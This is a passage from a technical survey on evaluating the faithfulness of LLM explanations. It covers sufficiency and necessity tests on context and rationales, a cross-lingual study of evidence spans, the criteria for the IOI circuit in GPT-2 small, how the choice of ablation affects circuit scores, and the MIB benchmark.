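| Whole document | 0.98 |
| Only the sentence naming the capital | 0.98 |
| Only a sentence about rainfall | 0.95 |
| No document | 0.95 |

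The rainfall sentence's Fid− of 0.03 looks excellent. Measuring against the empty context, as Carton and colleagues do for classifiers, would correctly give the sentence a score of zero. But the whole document adds only 0.03 over the empty context, which makes the normalised scores unstable.

Necessity is also hard to interpret here. If deleting the sentence about the capital barely changes the answer, the model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have used it and fallen back on memory once it was gone. Replacing "Cairo" with "Alexandria" in the document would show whether the model follows the document when it conflicts with memory, but not which source the model used when the two agreed.

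The same problem affects citations that the model itself writes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. A model could answer "Cairo" from memory and then cite a sentence that confirms it. The citation would be correct and useful for checking the answer, but unfaithful, because the model didn't get the answer from that sentence. If the model instead based its answer on a passage it misread, citing that passage would be faithful even though the passage doesn't support the answer.

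### Evidence that is sufficient but not needed

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, study models that explain non-English inputs in English, as a company might require for its auditors. They translated test examples from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain (a hate-speech dataset) into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. For each example, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B gave a label, copied one to three short spans from the input as evidence, and wrote an explanation. Only the language of the explanation varied.

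Banerjee and colleagues then tested comprehensiveness by masking the evidence and counting how often the label changed. They tested sufficiency by masking everything else and counting how often the label stayed the same. They also measured how much the evidence overlapped with what humans had marked. The table gives some results as percentages, with native-language explanations first and English explanations second.

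| Model and data | Label changes without the evidence | Label stays with only the evidence | Overlap with human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, e-SNLI, Hindi | 72 → 46 | 25 → 39 | 42 → 47 |
| Qwen, FEVER, Hindi | 58 → 10 | 33 → 61 | 20 → 24 |
| Qwen, FEVER, Chinese | 93 → 50 | 12 → 39 | 26 → 20 |
| Llama, e-SNLI, Arabic | 78 → 66 | 19 → 29 | 39 → 51 |
| Llama, HateXplain, Chinese | 88 → 68 | 11 → 26 | 33 → 26 |

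Asking for English explanations lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and language. The drop in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19 of them. Overlap with human evidence rose in 16, mostly on e-SNLI and FEVER. Accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point. On e-SNLI, the pattern held for five wordings of the prompt.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the English setting produces evidence that works as a summary but plays a smaller part in the prediction. In one of their Hindi examples, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining. With a Hindi explanation, the model cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed the label. With an English explanation, it cited only the rain, and masking that left the label unchanged. But the first test masked more of the sentence, so the example also reflects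 the amount of text masked.

Shorter evidence probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, since it would usually lower both scores. The fall in comprehensiveness and the rise in sufficiency both mean that the label changed less often after masking. For Qwen on Chinese FEVER, the label changed in 93 per cent of cases when the evidence was masked and in 88 per cent when everything else was. With English explanations, these figures fell to 50 and 61 per cent. The English instruction may have made the labels more stable under any masking, rather than making the model choose worse evidence. Masking random spans of the same length in both settings would help to distinguish these two explanations.

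Some sufficiency scores are also below chance. When Qwen was given just the Hindi evidence, it kept its e-SNLI label in 25 per cent of cases, while a random choice among the three labels would match a third of the time. The model may often predict "neutral" when most of the text is masked, in which case the score partly measures how often it originally predicted "neutral".

Whatever the cause, the evidence shown with English explanations was less often needed for the label, so Banerjee and colleagues' advice to audit explanations in the input language is reasonable. The two models they tested are small by current standards, and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

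### From the prompt to the model's components

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that input and output alone can't show whether a citation is faithful, because its definition of faithfulness requires that the model's internal computation used the cited document to construct the answer. Removal tests can show that an answer depends on a document, but not whether the citation came from that dependence or from something shallower, such as a matching name.

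Research on circuits looks inside the model in this way, treating it as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads (units that move information between tokens), and whose edges carry one component's output to another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early LLM, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured the model's performance *F* as the average difference between its scores for the right and wrong names.

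To test a circuit, they ran the model with the output of every head outside the circuit replaced by that head's average output on similar sentences containing three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. They then applied three criteria, where *M* is the full model, *C* the circuit and *K* a set of heads in the circuit.

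- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs like the full model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- **Completeness:** removing any set *K* has a similar effect on both, so |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is always small.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* whose removal makes *v* matter, so |*F*(*C*∖(*K*∪{*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large.

Faithfulness here means the same as sufficiency in research on input rationales. Completeness includes a necessity test, because when *K* is the whole circuit, it checks that the rest of the model does no better than a model with every head ablated. Completeness also requires the circuit to respond to ablations as the full model does.

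This matters when components duplicate each other. Suppose heads A and B can each produce a score difference of 3, and having both adds nothing. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. If we remove A, the circuit's score difference falls to 0 but the full model's stays at 3 because it still has B, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both heads is complete. It is also minimal, because each head matters once the other is gone, whereas Fid+ would score each head as unnecessary.

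Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The circuit's score difference was 0.46 away from the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of it. The circuit includes backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed. A simpler circuit without them came closer to the full model but failed the completeness test. Because 26 heads give about 67 million sets *K*, the researchers could test only some of them.

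### The choice of ablation

The result depends on what replaces the output of the removed components. Suppose a circuit contributes 2.0 to the score difference and the removed components normally contribute 1.5, for a total of 3.5. The removed components contribute 1.2 on average over the reference sentences, and −1.5 on a sentence in which the two names have swapped roles.

| What replaces the other components' output | Score difference | Share of the full model's |
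|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 2.0 | 57% |
| Their average output | 3.2 | 91% |
| Their output on the swapped sentence | 0.5 | 14% |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that faithfulness scores for published circuits are highly sensitive to how the ablation is done, even to choices that seem minor. They varied the replacement value, whether they ablated whole components or only the edges between them, and whether they did so at every token position or only at specific ones. They conclude that the scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

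They add that the ablation helps define the circuit's task. With average outputs, the circuit only has to work out which name is right, because the averages already carry the information that a name comes next. With zeros, the circuit may have to supply that information too. Two scores from different ablations can therefore both be correct because they measure different things, as do scores from deleting and silencing an edge in a GNN.

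Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) try to make comparisons more consistent with *MIB*, a benchmark of four tasks and five models for methods that interpret LLMs by examining their internals. Its circuit score, *r*, is Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency applied to *F*, with the fully ablated model in place of the empty input. The benchmark averages this score over circuits of different sizes, so a method can't score well just because one convenient size was chosen. A second measure averages |1 − *r*|. If a circuit outperforms the model and *r* is 1.3, the extra 0.3 raises the first measure but counts as error in the second. The second measure is therefore the better test of whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, while the first is useful for finding components that help with the task.

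The methods that performed best at finding circuits in *MIB* either estimated the effect of each component or edge from gradients, or optimised a mask over the model's graph, much as GNNExplainer does over a molecule. A common benchmark makes rankings of methods easier to compare, but using a fixed ablation doesn't show that it is right for every question.

### Which failures are new

Circuits have several of the same problems as input rationales. Duplicated evidence makes each copy look unnecessary when it is removed alone, large selections score well unless the test controls for size, and ablation can put the model into internal states that never occur in normal use. Averaging across prompts can also hide errors that go in opposite directions and cancel out.

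Label encoding is less of a risk if researchers use one circuit for a whole task. The selection is then the same for every prompt, so it can't reveal whether the answer is "Mary" or "John". If a method chose a new circuit for each prompt, its selection could encode the answer.

One new difficulty is that a circuit's score can depend on parts of the model that nobody tested. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs, the model's other main layers, running. Their 26 heads are therefore sufficient only when all the MLPs are running too, and describing the circuit as 18 per cent of the model's heads makes it sound more compact than it is. Input tests have a milder version of this problem when they remove words from a document but leave the question and instructions in place.

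For spans of a prompt, the main new difficulty is that some of the evidence for an answer may not be in the prompt. A classifier can also favour a label on an empty input, but an LLM can supply a specific and correct answer from its training. The right explanation is then an empty rationale, which ContextCite can in principle return by giving every sentence a weight of zero, but which a system that must always cite something cannot.
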